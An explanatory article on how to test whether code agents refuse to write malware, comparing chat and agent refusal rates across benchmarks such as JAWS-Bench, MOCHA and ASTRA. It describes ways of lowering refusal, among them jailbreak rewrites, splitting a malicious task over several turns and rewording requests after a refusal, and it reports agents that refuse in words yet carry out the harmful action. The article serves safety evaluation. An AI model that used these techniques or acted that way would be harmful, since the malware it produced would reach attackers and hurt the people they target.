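# Testing whether code agents refuse to produce malicious code, and why chat refusal tests fall short

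## What a refusal test measures in a chat model and in a code agent

A refusal test measures how often an AI system declines to help with requests that the tester considers harmful. Developers and outside researchers run these tests on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In programming, the harmful requests are mostly for malware, such as software that spies on people, locks their files for ransom or breaks into other machines. The method dates from when models could only answer in text. Many programmers now use the same models through code agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenHands, which open a project's files, change them and run the result. A test built for text covers only part of what an agent can do with a harmful request.

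### One request, one reply, one label

In a basic chat refusal test, the tester sends one harmful request to a chat-only model (a language model without tools), and the model returns one reply. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model, labels the reply as a refusal or as help. The tester repeats this for a collection of requests and reports the percentage refused. If the model declines 170 of 200 requests, its refusal rate is 85%.

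Current models are still scored this way. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces an index for comparing models and defines the refusal rate as the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses. The index combines this rate with the percentage of harmless requests that the model answers, because otherwise a model that refused everything would score highest. The paper lists malicious tool calls, the harmful actions of an agent, only as future scope.

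Even this simple percentage depends on what the tester asks for. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a systematic review of request collections, Young and Moody (2026) separate requests for knowledge, such as how a keylogger (a program that records what someone types) works, from requests for code, such as a working keylogger. In their own unpublished benchmark, thirteen coding models refused nearly all the knowledge requests but fewer of the matching code requests, with gaps ranging from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. Outsiders cannot yet check these figures, but if they are roughly right, a tester could change a model's score substantially just by changing the mix of requests. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) adds that the mix matters because a coding model that complies may produce a program that works as delivered, rather than just an explanation.

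How a model responds to harmful requests also depends on its setting. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website than through the bare programming interface, because the website adds safety instructions to the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's message. A chat score therefore applies only to the setting in which the model was tested, and running the model as a code agent changes that setting far more than adding a few instructions does.

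### The loop of a code agent

A code agent is a language model that a harness runs in a loop. The harness is ordinary software that gives the model its instructions and a list of tools, carries out the tool calls the model makes, and returns the results.

*Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark JAWS-Bench, formally describes how a code agent works. The agent has a workspace, which is a set of files, and a fixed set of tools. Each tool takes some arguments and the current state of the workspace, and returns an observation, such as the text of a file or an error message. Tools that only read or search leave the workspace unchanged, while tools that write, install or execute can change it. In a run, which researchers often call a trajectory, the model picks a tool, receives the observation, and then picks the next tool with the workspace as the last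 call left it. By the tenth call, the agent is working with material that it read or wrote in the previous nine, so the user's request is only one of many things in its context.

In their experiments, the agent could create, read, change, delete and execute any file in the workspace and read the log, though the researchers restricted its network access. OpenHands ran without human input for at most 100 rounds per request. Other researchers use "agent" for much simpler systems. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave their models a handful of tools but no planning module or memory. Two published refusal rates "for agents" can therefore come from very different software.

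A harmless task shows how a code agent differs from a chat model. Suppose a librarian has a program that lists overdue loans, and it crashes whenever a loan has no due date. She pastes the faulty function into a chat-only model and asks for a correction. The model returns a new function, perhaps with a sentence of explanation. She then copies the code into the file and runs it herself, and comes back if it still crashes.

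With a code agent she types one sentence asking for the crash to go away, and the run might go like this:

1. **Request.** The harness sends the model its own instructions, the list of tools and her sentence.
2. **Plan.** The model writes a short plan: find the function, reproduce the crash, repair it.
3. **Tool call.** The model asks to see the folder and then to open the main file. The harness carries out both calls.
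4. **Observation.** The harness returns the file's contents, and the model finds the line that assumes every loan has a date.
5. **Next call.** The model edits the line and runs the program. A second function fails for the same reason, so it edits that one and runs the program again.
6. **Stop.** The list prints correctly, the model writes a closing message and the harness ends the run.

The chat model produced one reply. The agent produced perhaps ten outputs, and most of them were actions.

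### Where an agent can decline

An agent has no reason to refuse the librarian's task. If the task were harmful, the same run would give the agent at least four chances to stop.

The agent could decline **at the request**, before it takes any action. A refusal at this point most resembles one in the chat test, although the model also receives the harness's instructions and a list of tools.

A code agent could decline after reading the files. A request to complete a missing function sounds like ordinary programming, and perhaps only the rest of the project shows that the function belongs to spyware. A chat-only model that receives just the request has nothing else to judge by. Saha and colleagues tried a defence based on this distinction, in which they told the agent to examine the request first and then the workspace, and to refuse if either looked dangerous.

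A code agent could decline before writing any code, once it has worked out what the finished program would do. It may also partly comply at this point by writing a teaching example or a deliberately incomplete version.

A code agent could refuse after writing malicious code but before executing it. This keeps the agent from running the program but still leaves the user with the file. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test in which agents attack phone applications, 66 runs contained a refusal, and in 51 of those it came in the final turn. The attack still worked in 11 of the 66, because the agent had saved it before refusing or carried on afterwards.

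An agent can also refuse after complying at the first step. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate a phone, found markedly more refusals across the whole run than at the first step alone, though several agents never refused at all. The size of the difference may not carry over to programming tasks, but a tester who checks only the first step could miss real refusals in a code agent as well.

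A refusal by the model also differs from a block by the software around it. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has added a classifier, a separate program that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025) lists safety training as a model-level measure, and sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment) and network limits as product-level measures. If a classifier, sandbox or network limit stops an action, the model has not refused it, so a tester who wants to know about the model has to record refusals and blocks separately.

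A refusal in a chat ends the exchange unless the user writes again, but a code agent's harness may prompt the model again automatically. Saha and colleagues describe runs in which OpenHands followed the model's refusal with a scripted message telling it to continue. A model can also refuse in words and take harmful actions in the same run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports this for all six models tested, on tasks outside programming. A judge who reads only the closing message of such a run would record a refusal.

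### Compliance rate and attack success rate

Studies of code agents usually count cooperation where chat tests count refusals. Two figures recur, and Saha and colleagues define both over the full set of harmful requests:

- **Compliance rate** is the share of harmful requests that the agent agrees to work on.
- **Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of harmful requests that the agent agrees to work on and that end in output the judge labels harmful.

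Suppose a tester sends an agent 200 harmful requests, and the agent starts work on 120 of them and produces harmful code for 90. The compliance rate is 60% and the ASR is 45%. (Dividing 90 by 120 would instead give the share of accepted requests that end in harmful code, which is 75%.) The compliance rate can be much higher than the ASR. In the many-file part of JAWS-Bench, an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, complied with 85% of the requests but had an ASR of 45%.

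In the simplest part of JAWS-Bench, an "attack" is a single plain request made in an empty folder. It counts as successful in the ASR if the agent writes the malware, even if the code doesn't run.

Subtracting the compliance rate from 100% is also a risky way to calculate the refusal rate. The JAWS-Bench judge can answer "unclear", and it is instructed to count an empty workspace as a refusal. An agent that tried to write the program but saved nothing may therefore get the same label as one that declined to write it. This difference may not matter much when assessing immediate damage, but it matters a great deal when assessing whether the model's safety training worked, since a more competent agent might have finished the program.

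### Tests that measure something else

The term "code security" often covers three other kinds of test besides refusal tests, and a good result on one of them is not evidence of a good result on a refusal test.

In **vulnerability tests**, the tester asks for ordinary software, as an honest user would, and then inspects the code for security holes. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) does this inspection for code that language models generate. Young and Moody complain that surveys regularly confuse these tests with refusal tests, and their review excludes several benchmarks for that reason. A model could refuse every request for malware and still write a login page that any intruder can get past, so the two kinds of test measure separate properties.

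**Prompt-injection tests** also start from an honest user, but somebody else has hidden hostile instructions in material that the agent reads. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) tested this with skill files, which tell a coding agent how to carry out a particular kind of task. The attack failed 111 times against a Gemini agent and 732 times against a Qwen agent, but the agent explicitly refused in only 112 of these 843 runs. In some of the others, it mentioned the hostile step and went on with the user's task. Counting refusals would therefore miss most of the runs in which the agent stayed safe. The right response to prompt injection is usually to ignore the planted instruction and finish the work. JAWS-Bench also puts malicious code in the workspace, but its user is the attacker, so the agent should decline the task.

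Capability tests measure how good an agent is at hacking. In one such test, MobileCybench, agents found 19 distinct vulnerabilities. Refusals interfere with this measurement. Claude Code running Opus 4.8 refused in 34.6% of the runs in one of the settings, so its results there probably understate its skill. Refusal studies have the reverse problem, since a weak agent can have a low attack success rate (ASR) because it cannot write working malware.

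Some developers now report these measurements separately. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) shows how far they can diverge in a single model. On single harmful requests in chat, Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. It did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card, and at least as well as both Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model, on every reported test of hacking skill. But as an agent in Claude Code and computer-use settings, without the extra safeguards of the finished product, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of all the models Anthropic compared. The chat result alone would not have revealed this.

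A chat refusal score describes how a model answered a particular set of harmful requests in chat. Applying it to an agent built on the same model requires evidence that refusals carry over when the model gets tools, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's finding from February 2026 that certain kinds of misuse by Claude Opus 4.6 in graphical interfaces were "absent or much rarer in text-only interactions". Those pilot tests did not involve code. Settling the matter for code agents requires giving the same model the same harmful requests both in chat and as part of the agent, then comparing the results.

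## Evidence that the same model refuses less often as an agent

Saha and colleagues made this comparison with seven models from 2024 and 2025 as part of their work on JAWS-Bench. Each model received the same requests once directly, with no tools, and once through OpenHands in an empty workspace, the simplest of the benchmark's three workspace types. The requests were all explicit, meaning they named the malicious program the user wanted. They came from *RMCBench* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which has 80 explicit requests and 102 implicit ones that describe what a program should do without naming its purpose.

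| Model | ASR without an agent | ASR as an agent | Change in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.14% | 15.00% | −19.14 | 0.44 |
| o1 | 10.00% | 18.75% | +8.75 | 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.42% | 63.75% | +20.33 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.25% | 26.25% | +15.00 | 2.33 |
| Mistral Large | 32.35% | 57.50% | +25.15 | 1.78 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.75% | 60.00% | +6.25 | 1.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.00% | 72.50% | +37.50 | 2.07 |

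Six of the seven models had a higher attack success rate (ASR) as agents than in chat, while GPT-4.1 had a lower one. Llama-3-8B, the smallest model, changed most: its rates correspond to harmful output for 28 of the 80 requests in chat and 58 as an agent. Mistral Large's ASR rose by 25 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1's by 20. Qwen3-235B and o1 had the lowest rates in chat, with harmful output for nine and eight requests, but as agents they produced it for 21 and 15. Llama-3.1-70B's ASR rose least, though the model already wrote malware for more than half of the requests in chat. According to Saha and colleagues, tests with the 2024 benchmark RedCode had also shown that models were safer without an agent.

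The table shows how often the models produced something harmful, which is not quite the same as how often they failed to refuse. The two rates were close for the agents, which had an average compliance rate of 47% and an average ASR of 45% on explicit requests, but the comparison gives no compliance rate for the models without an agent. Some of those models' replies may have been attempts to help that were too incomplete for the judge to call harmful, and an agent has many more calls in which to turn a fragment into a whole program. Part of the rise could therefore come from more complete work rather than fewer refusals.

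### The size of the rise

Saha and colleagues report that using an agent multiplies the ASR by 1.6 on average, which is the mean of the seven ratios in the last column (1.58 before rounding). Averaging the ASRs first gives a smaller ratio of about 1.4, since the mean ASR is 31.4% without an agent and 44.8% with one.

The mean of the ratios is higher because a small rise can double a low starting rate. Qwen3-235B has a ratio of 2.33 for a rise of 15 points, while DeepSeek-R1 has a ratio of only 1.47 for a rise of 20. Both calculations are valid, but the 13-point difference between the means is the better measure of how much more malware came out of these tests. Neither average is much use for predicting how another model will behave, since the individual ratios range from 0.44 to 2.33.

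### Why GPT-4.1 went the other way

As an agent, GPT-4.1 had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of the seven models, which Saha and colleagues attribute partly to their own setup. When they judged the whole runs, GPT-4.1 had complied in about 35% of cases. However, it often asked the user for clarification, and no human was present to answer. In many of these runs, the model never changed the workspace, and the refusal judge counts an unchanged workspace as a refusal if it is empty.

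GPT-4.1's compliance rate as an agent is therefore 15% if the judge looks at the files and about 35% if it looks at the run. A real user would probably have answered the model's questions, and if every run in which it complied had then ended in malware, the ASR would have been about 35%, almost the same as in chat. The result is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 refuses more as an agent and no evidence that it refuses less.

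Results were similar in SWE-Agent, another open-source code agent. GPT-4.1 complied with 33.75% of the explicit requests and had an ASR of 28.75%, again below its 34.14% in chat. The harness made a large difference, as the same model produced harmful output for 23 of the 80 requests in SWE-Agent and for 12 in OpenHands. On the implicit requests, its ASR was higher in OpenHands (49%) than in SWE-Agent (33%). Saha and colleagues also report figures for OpenAI's Codex agent, but they had to run it with a different model, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, so those figures cannot show how the harness affected GPT-4.1.

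### Refusals that the agent reverses

Saha and colleagues attribute the rise in the other models to what happens after a refusal. In some logged runs, the model declined at first but began to plan after the automatic message to continue. While planning, it often recast the task as something more acceptable, such as a demonstration, which it then expanded into a full program over the following tool calls. The researchers conclude that planning, tool use and repeated self-correction gradually weaken the model's initial refusal.

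This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper illustrates the reversal with a single run, from GPT-4.1, the one model whose ASR fell, and does not count how many other runs included one. If only a few did, the reversal could not explain an increase like that of Llama-3-8B, which produced harmful output for 30 more requests as an agent than in chat.

The automatic message also makes it hard to tell what caused a reversal. In chat, the model answered once, so its refusal was final. In OpenHands, the model received an automatic instruction to carry on in whatever way it thought suitable and never to ask for a human response, much like a user who ignores the refusal and asks again. Chat models sometimes give way to such users too. *WildCode Revisited* reports conversations from real chat logs in which a model without tools first refused and then wrote the code after a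 follow-up message. Some of those refusals were about the size of the job rather than harm, but the conversations show that a model can reverse itself without being an agent.

Testing the chat model with the same automatic message, and the agent without it, would help distinguish between the explanations. If the chat model reversed its refusals as often as the agent, the tools would have little to do with the reversals. If the agent still reversed its refusals without the message, Saha and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger.

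A longer run also gives the model more chances to refuse, as the late refusals in the phone study and in MobileCybench showed. To know whether a code agent's loop lowers refusal overall, a tester would have to count both the runs where the model first refused but later produced malware and the runs where it first agreed but later refused.

### Eighty requests and one attempt

The agent attempted each task once, so the results do not show how much its score would change on a second attempt. With only 80 requests, a rate near 50% also has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The rises for Llama-3.1-70B (five requests, from 43 to 48) and o1 (seven requests) could each be due to chance. The larger rises for Llama-3-8B, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 are unlikely to be due to chance.

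If a test has 80 requests, every result should be a multiple of 1.25%. All seven agent results and four of the results without an agent are, but the other three, for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large, are not. DeepSeek-R1's 43.42% would fit 33 harmful replies out of 76, and Mistral Large's 32.35% would fit 22 out of 68, so perhaps some replies failed or received no label. If those counts are right, both models still gave harmful replies more often as agents. Even if every missing reply had been harmful, their rates in chat would have been 46% and 42.5%, well below the 64% and 57.5% they reached as agents.

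The 34.14% figure for GPT-4.1 is more troubling. The only fraction with a denominator of 80 or less that matches it is 14 out of 41, and only if someone truncated the percentage instead of rounding it. In that case, almost half of the replies would be missing from the comparison, and the apparent fall from 34% to 15% would mean very little. This is an inference from the decimals alone, and checking the logs could quickly settle the question.

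A year before Saha and colleagues, Chen and colleagues gave the same 80 explicit requests to Llama-3-8B, also without tools. Their judge, ChatGPT-4, labelled 23.75% of the replies harmful. Saha and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, and perhaps different settings, and report 35% for what appears to be the same model. These differences alone changed the result by 11 points, more than running the model as an agent did for o1 or Llama-3.1-70B. A chat score from one paper is therefore a poor baseline for an agent score from another, even when the requests and the model are the same.

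### Causes that also lower refusal in chat

Turning a chat model into an agent changes several things at once. The model works with existing code as well as a description, works over many turns, receives new instructions, and can act on a computer. Chat experiments can test the effects of some of these changes without giving the model tools.

**Code in the input.** Chen and colleagues tested eleven models, released between 2022 and 2024, with 473 requests for malicious code. In 282 requests, the researchers described the program in words. In the other 191, they gave the model existing malicious code and asked it to fill in a missing part or translate the code into another language. On average, the models refused 40.36% of the requests in words and 11.52% of the requests with code. All eleven refused less often when the request contained code. ChatGPT-4 refused 53.9% of the requests in words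 and 8.9% of those with code.

The programs requested with code do not match those requested in words one for one. The missing code also averaged less than four lines, so a model that filled it in added little. However, the average for requests in words includes 102 implicit requests and 100 that carried a jailbreak text (a standard passage meant to talk a model out of refusing). The models refused 60.8% of the 80 explicit requests, so the drop to 11.52% is larger when compared with those alone.

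None of this involved an agent, so an agent that refuses less when it sees malicious code may just be behaving as the model does in chat. But an empty workspace has no code in it when the request arrives, so the effect can begin only after the agent writes its first file. It might explain why a model that has started work rarely goes back to refusing, but not why it gives up its first refusal.

**Several turns.** *MOCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) compared malicious coding requests sent in one message with requests that a language model had split into up to five smaller coding tasks, sent one after another. Rejection rates fell sharply when the task was split, with the largest falls for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (54.1, apparently in percentage points), GPT-4o (45.0) and a version of Claude Haiku (37.5). The models had no tools, and nobody ran the code.

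This experiment measured more than the difference between one turn and several. Zhou and colleagues tried to make each small task look as harmless as possible, and they disguised many of them further. Some turns were harmless on their own, so answering them was not obviously a failure. They also wrote all the turns in advance, whereas a real attacker would adapt to the model's replies, so a live conversation might have produced a larger fall.

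The comparison with a code agent is therefore loose. An agent also works through a task in small steps, and a single step, such as creating a file or correcting an error, may look ordinary. But the agent chooses the steps itself, and in Saha and colleagues' comparison, the original request, which named the malware, came at the start of the run. A model that continues after such a request has had more warning than the models in MOCHA. The chat result does show that a long exchange can lower refusal without any tools.

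OpenHands prompts the model to act as a helpful programming expert, and instructions can change refusal rates in chat as well. Zhou and colleagues gave some of their chat models a short system prompt to reject requests that appeared malicious. The average rejection rate rose from 14.3% to 28.5% for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, barely changed for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and fell from 22.8% to 18.3% for Llama-3.2-3B.

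Agents respond just as unevenly to safety prompts. The safety check that Saha and colleagues added to their agents' instructions lowered compliance in the many-file workspace by roughly 19 to 43 points for four of five models, but hardly changed it for Qwen3-235B. If a few sentences can lower compliance by that much, some of the difference between chat and agent may come from the harness's instructions rather than from what it allows the model to do.

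The wording of the request also matters in both settings. In chat, the models that Chen and colleagues tested refused 60.8% of explicit requests but only 28.4% of implicit ones. The agents that Saha and colleagues tested had an average ASR of 45% on explicit requests and 71% on implicit ones. Both ASR columns in the table cover only explicit requests, so wording cannot explain the difference between them. However, the overall ASR of 58% that Saha and colleagues report for the empty workspace includes implicit requests, so comparing it with the 31% for chat would make the effect of the agent look about twice as large as it was.

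Code in the input, a long exchange, new instructions and a follow-up after a refusal can each make a model refuse less often, even without tools, and a chat test could include all of them. None of the experiments shows how much each one contributes to the difference in JAWS-Bench. The effects may overlap, so the drops in refusal rate cannot be added together.

### What tools and the harness add

One cause depends on tools. A model that can act may refuse in words and carry out the request anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira still recorded 219 such cases after adding safety instructions. In 167 of them, the model made exactly one forbidden tool call, so a gradual weakening of its refusals over a long run is an unlikely explanation. This may happen more or less often in programming tasks, but a chat test could not have detected it, because a chat-only model has no tools to carry out a request it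 has refused.

A harness may also make it harder for the model to refuse. Most harnesses give the model a list of actions, which often doesn't include refusing. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes MOSAIC, a method that adds an explicit step for reasoning about safety and makes refusal one of the actions the model can choose. GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks without MOSAIC and more than 90% with it, while still completing at least 93% of the harmless ones.

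The 0% may partly reflect the original setup, which had no refusal action to record. But GPT-4o's harm score also fell, from 0.31 to 0.07, so the model's behaviour did change. The experiment shows that a low refusal rate in an agent need not be a fixed property of the model or an unavoidable result of giving it tools. It compares one kind of agent with another, so it does not show that an agent can refuse more than the same model in chat.

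### Comparisons from 2026

More recent models also show a gap, although the 2026 comparisons were not designed to isolate the effect of tools. In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, Kumar and Maple (July 2026) reported that models refused almost every request in chat, producing harmful output in 8 of 816 attempts, but produced it in all 816 attempts in an editor's coding agent. The requests were not mainly for malware. Two of the three sources were the general collections AdvBench and HarmBench, in which Zhou and colleagues counted only 36 and 16 requests for code, respectively.

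*Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026), also from July, compared two ways of presenting the same unsafe operations to agents. When the researchers asked directly for the operations in the part of their test set labelled "Code", the agents refused 44.36% of the requests. When they placed the same operations inside realistic testing and debugging work, 73.61% succeeded. The agents had tools in both conditions, so tools alone cannot explain the change.

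The paper subtracts the refusal rate from the success rate and reports a gap of 29.25 points. This gap is hard to interpret because the two rates measure different things. If 100 requests lead to 44 refusals, as many as 56 could succeed, and the agents' 74% success rate is only 18 points above that. Assuming that no run counts as both a refusal and a success, the agents refused at most 26% of the operations when these were part of ordinary work, so refusal fell from 44% by at least 18 points.

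In the part of the test set labelled "Text", the same subtraction gives a gap of 25.91 points, but the refusal rate may have risen or fallen. The agents refused 28% of the direct requests. When the operations were part of realistic work, 54% succeeded, so the agents could have refused up to 46%. Some of the failures came from agents that tried and could not do the job. We would need the number of refusals during realistic work to tell which way the rate moved.

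## Choosing the requests: ASTRA and other corpora

The choice of requests can affect a refusal test's results more than giving the model tools does. In Saha and colleagues' experiments, tools raised the average ASR by 13 points, while the agents' ASR was 26 points higher on implicit requests than on explicit ones. Most testers take their requests from a refusal corpus, a published collection of harmful requests for measuring how often a system declines. The corpora differ so much that the choice of corpus largely determines what the test measures.

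### Four decisions about the requests

A tester has to decide whether to ask for code or for knowledge. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, argue that no test should combine the two in one rate. A model that explains attack techniques but refuses to write malware could get the same score as one that writes malware but refuses to explain it, even though the second is far more dangerous. Refusing to share knowledge also hinders defenders, teachers and researchers, who depend on open discussion of attacks. Requests for code are the better choice for testing a code agent, because an agent asked only for an explanation may never use its tools.

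Another decision is how openly to state the harmful purpose. Besides plain explicit and implicit requests, some corpora include requests with jailbreak text added, and others include requests that give a respectable reason, such as an authorised security test. A model may respond very differently to the same task in each of these forms.

The tester can also send the request in one message or spread it over several. Ten of the thirteen corpora in Young and Moody's review use single messages only, and MOCHA is the only one built around conversations. None of the thirteen covers a user who gives an agent one small task after another.

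Finally, the tester can supply text alone or text with files. Most corpora contain only text, though RMCBench puts existing code into some requests, and RedCode and JAWS-Bench target agents. A request that comes with files can be worded harmlessly even if the project it refers to is harmful.

### Why refusal rates from different corpora cannot be compared

The thirteen corpora appeared between July 2023 and October 2025 and contain between 100 and 12,662 requests each. Young and Moody decided not to average refusal rates across them, because the requests and the scoring differ too much for an average to be meaningful.

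Eleven models refused an average of 28.7% of the requests in RMCBench, and 29 models refused an average of 60.9% of the basic requests in MalwareBench, a 2025 corpus by Li and colleagues. RMCBench includes many requests that contain malicious code, which models refuse far less often. The two studies also tested different models and scored them differently, so the higher average doesn't show that the models in the later study were safer.

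MalwareBench also shows how much the form of a request affects refusal rates when the task stays the same. Li and colleagues wrote 320 requests for malicious code and rewrote each one with eleven jailbreak methods, producing 3,520 requests. The average refusal rate fell from 60.9% for the original requests to 39.9% for the rewritten ones. A paper that reports only "the refusal rate on MalwareBench" could mean either figure. The 3,520 requests cover only 320 tasks, so the corpus is less varied than its size suggests.

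Scam2Prompt, another 2025 corpus, barely measures refusal. Its 1,559 requests read like ordinary programming tasks and never mention anything harmful. The danger is that a model will answer with code containing the address of a scam website, which it may have picked up in training. The model should write the program without that address, since refusing would fail an honest user. The corpus contains only requests that had produced malicious code from all four models used to build it. A wider group of models produced malicious code at rates from 12.7% to 43.8%, but those rates apply only to requests selected in this way.

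The corpora don't share a list of malware types either. MOCHA uses 13 families and CySecBench, the largest corpus, uses ten types of attack, while several others have no formal list. Young and Moody merged the lists into 22 categories. Spyware, ransomware and trojans appear in at least seven corpora each, but attacks on firmware, connected devices and the software supply chain appear in very few. A model could score well on most of these corpora without being tested on those attacks.

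Two refusal rates are comparable only if they were measured with the same requests, judge and settings, whether they are for two chat-only models, two agents or one of each.

### A bank of labelled requests

Sorting the requests before using them can reduce this problem. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody collected 6,675 requests from eight corpora and had five language models label each one as a request for code or for knowledge. A label needed at least three votes. This produced 4,748 requests for executable code, 1,923 for knowledge and four without a clear label.

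| Corpus | Requests | Code | Knowledge | Agreement between judges | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | 1,995 | 1,993 | 2 | 92.5% | −0.020 |
| CySecBench (part) | 1,820 | 702 | 1,118 | 83.9% | 0.664 |
| Scam2Prompt (part) | 1,377 | 971 | 406 | 90.1% | 0.768 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 123 | 393 | 96.3% | 0.910 |
| RMCBench | 473 | 473 | 0 | 97.5% | −0.012 |
| MalwareBench (original requests) | 320 | 320 | 0 | 98.9% | −0.006 |
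| RedCode (part) | 160 | 160 | 0 | 85.0% | −0.081 |
| JailbreakBench (part) | 10 | 6 | 4 | 95.6% | not calculated |
| All | 6,675 | 4,748 | 1,923 | 90.4% | 0.767 |

Some well-known corpora in the table have little to do with writing malware. Fewer than a quarter of the requests in AdvBench ask for code. That share depends on how a code request is defined. MOCHA counted only 36 in AdvBench, compared with 123 here.

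The last column, Fleiss' kappa, measures how much more often several judges agree than they would by chance. The formula is:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, which is the share of pairs of judges who gave a request the same label, averaged over all requests. Five judges form ten pairs. If four choose "code" and one chooses "knowledge", six of the ten pairs agree, so the agreement on that request is 60%. P_e is the agreement we would expect if the judges assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they did.

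Across the whole bank, observed agreement was 90.4%. The reported figures imply that about 71% of the votes were for "code", so two random votes would match about 59% of the time (0.71² + 0.29²). The judges' agreement was about 32 points above chance, out of a possible 41, which gives a kappa of 0.767. A widely used scale classes this as "substantial" agreement.

Kappa can drop sharply when nearly every item has the same label. In ASTRA, about 96% of the votes were for "code". Judges who always answered "code" would have agreed every time, and random votes in the same proportion would have matched about 93% of the time. The judges actually agreed 92.5% of the time, so kappa was slightly below zero.

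The judges agreed about equally often on RedCode (85.0%) and CySecBench (83.9%), but kappa was −0.081 for RedCode and 0.664 for CySecBench. RedCode's low kappa doesn't mean that its labels are worse.

*Code as a Weapon* therefore recommends reporting raw agreement alongside kappa when one label accounts for more than 95% of a corpus. This is sensible, but high raw agreement on such a corpus is weak evidence too. The panel labelled only two ASTRA requests as knowledge, so ASTRA hardly tests whether the judges can tell the two kinds of request apart. The same problem arises when judges label an agent's runs and the agent refuses almost nothing or almost everything.

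### What the labels leave open

The judges mostly agreed on whether a request asked for code (kappa = 0.767). They did not judge whether the request was harmful or whether any model refused it. None of the thirteen corpora in the review reports Fleiss' kappa or a similar statistic for its refusal labels, and the prompt bank does not supply one.

Nobody checked the bank's labels against human judgement either. The main evidence that they are stable is a comparison with the earlier bank of 3,133 requests, which a different panel had labelled with a kappa of 0.876. The two panels gave the same label to 94.45% of those requests. That agreement is impressive, but the panels were less independent than *Code as a Weapon* claims. It presents them as having no judge in common, but Qwen3-Coder-Next was on both, and GLM-5.1 on the newer panel is an update of GLM-5 on the older one.

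The two papers also differ on the earlier labels. In the original paper, Young and Moody report that every request reached the three-vote threshold, but in the later paper, 98 of the same requests are classed as ambiguous. Anyone using the earlier bank should recalculate the labels from the individual votes.

Individual judges labelled between 60.6% and 73.7% of the requests as code, so a tester who relied on one judge instead of a panel could end up with a noticeably different set. The full panel split three to two on 318 requests. One of these asked for a method of hiding what a program does, which could mean either a program or an explanation. The four requests that received no label all asked for a game or an app that promotes some kind of harm. To deal with borderline requests like these, a tester can keep only the 5,134 on which all five judges agreed, or check whether the result changes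 without the close votes.

Testers should not expect a model to refuse all 4,748 code requests. Scam2Prompt supplies 971 of them, about a fifth, which state no harmful purpose. A model that helps with these and leaves out the scam address has done nothing wrong. ASTRA supplies another 42%, so any average over the whole bank depends heavily on how a model responds to the style of ASTRA's requests.

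### How ASTRA generates requests

ASTRA (Xu, Cheng et al., 2025) is a system from Purdue University that generates test requests for AI programming assistants and adapts them to the model under test. (It is unrelated to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra.) ASTRA aims to use requests that a developer might plausibly make, rather than fixed lists of requests or elaborate fictional scenes meant to confuse a model.

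The system starts with a knowledge graph, a map of the subject. Experts choose several ways requests can vary, such as bug type, kind of program and programming task, and arrange the categories under each from general to specific. The researchers tried having a language model build these upper levels, but it produced too many or too few categories and sometimes left out important ones.

A language model fills in the lowest level, where there are too many details to list by hand. Asking it for a long list produced repetitions, so the system first prompts it for different aspects of the subject and then for examples within each aspect. Another model discards duplicates and anything off topic. In a trial on the safety problems of an email agent, this method raised the number of distinct examples from about 30 to about 260.

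ASTRA then looks for borderline requests. It generates 3,000 requests spread evenly across the map and submits them to a panel of language models, defended models and programs that scan code for flaws. The share of the panel that finds a safety problem is the request's estimated risk. ASTRA estimates each category's risk from the requests within it, and in later rounds it samples more from risky categories while still exploring the others. The most useful requests are those on which the panel disagrees.

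The steps so far are the same for every model. When ASTRA tests a particular model, it begins with the borderline requests and uses the replies to update its estimates for that model. If the model fails on one request, ASTRA tries more from the same category. If the model refuses, ASTRA prompts it for its reasoning, compares this with reasons that other models gave in advance, and rewords the request where the reasoning seems weak. The requests that made the model fail can later be used to train it to be safer.

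ASTRA is designed to concentrate on requests that are likely to succeed. This makes it good at finding failures, but its attack success rate (ASR) doesn't estimate how often a typical harmful request would succeed.

### Two domains with different right answers

Xu and colleagues tested two domains that are easy to confuse, and only one of them, "software security guidance", tests refusal. In that domain, the user wants help with an attack, and the assistant fails if it reveals how to carry one out. In "secure code generation", the user asks for ordinary software, and the assistant fails if the code contains a security flaw.

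The researchers' own experiments show how misleading a refusal rate would be in the secure-code domain. They compared three defences there:

- A guardrail, which screens requests and replies, refused 61% of the requests designed to produce insecure code but also 46% of harmless ones.
- Circuit breaking, which trains a model to produce garbled text when a request looks unsafe, led to refusal rates of 68% and 58%.
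- Deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before answering, led to refusal rates of only 2% and 0%.

The deliberative model ranked last by refusal but was the most consistent defence. It wrote insecure code for only 13% to 17% of the requests, depending on the task, while the guardrail's rate reached 44% for one kind of task.

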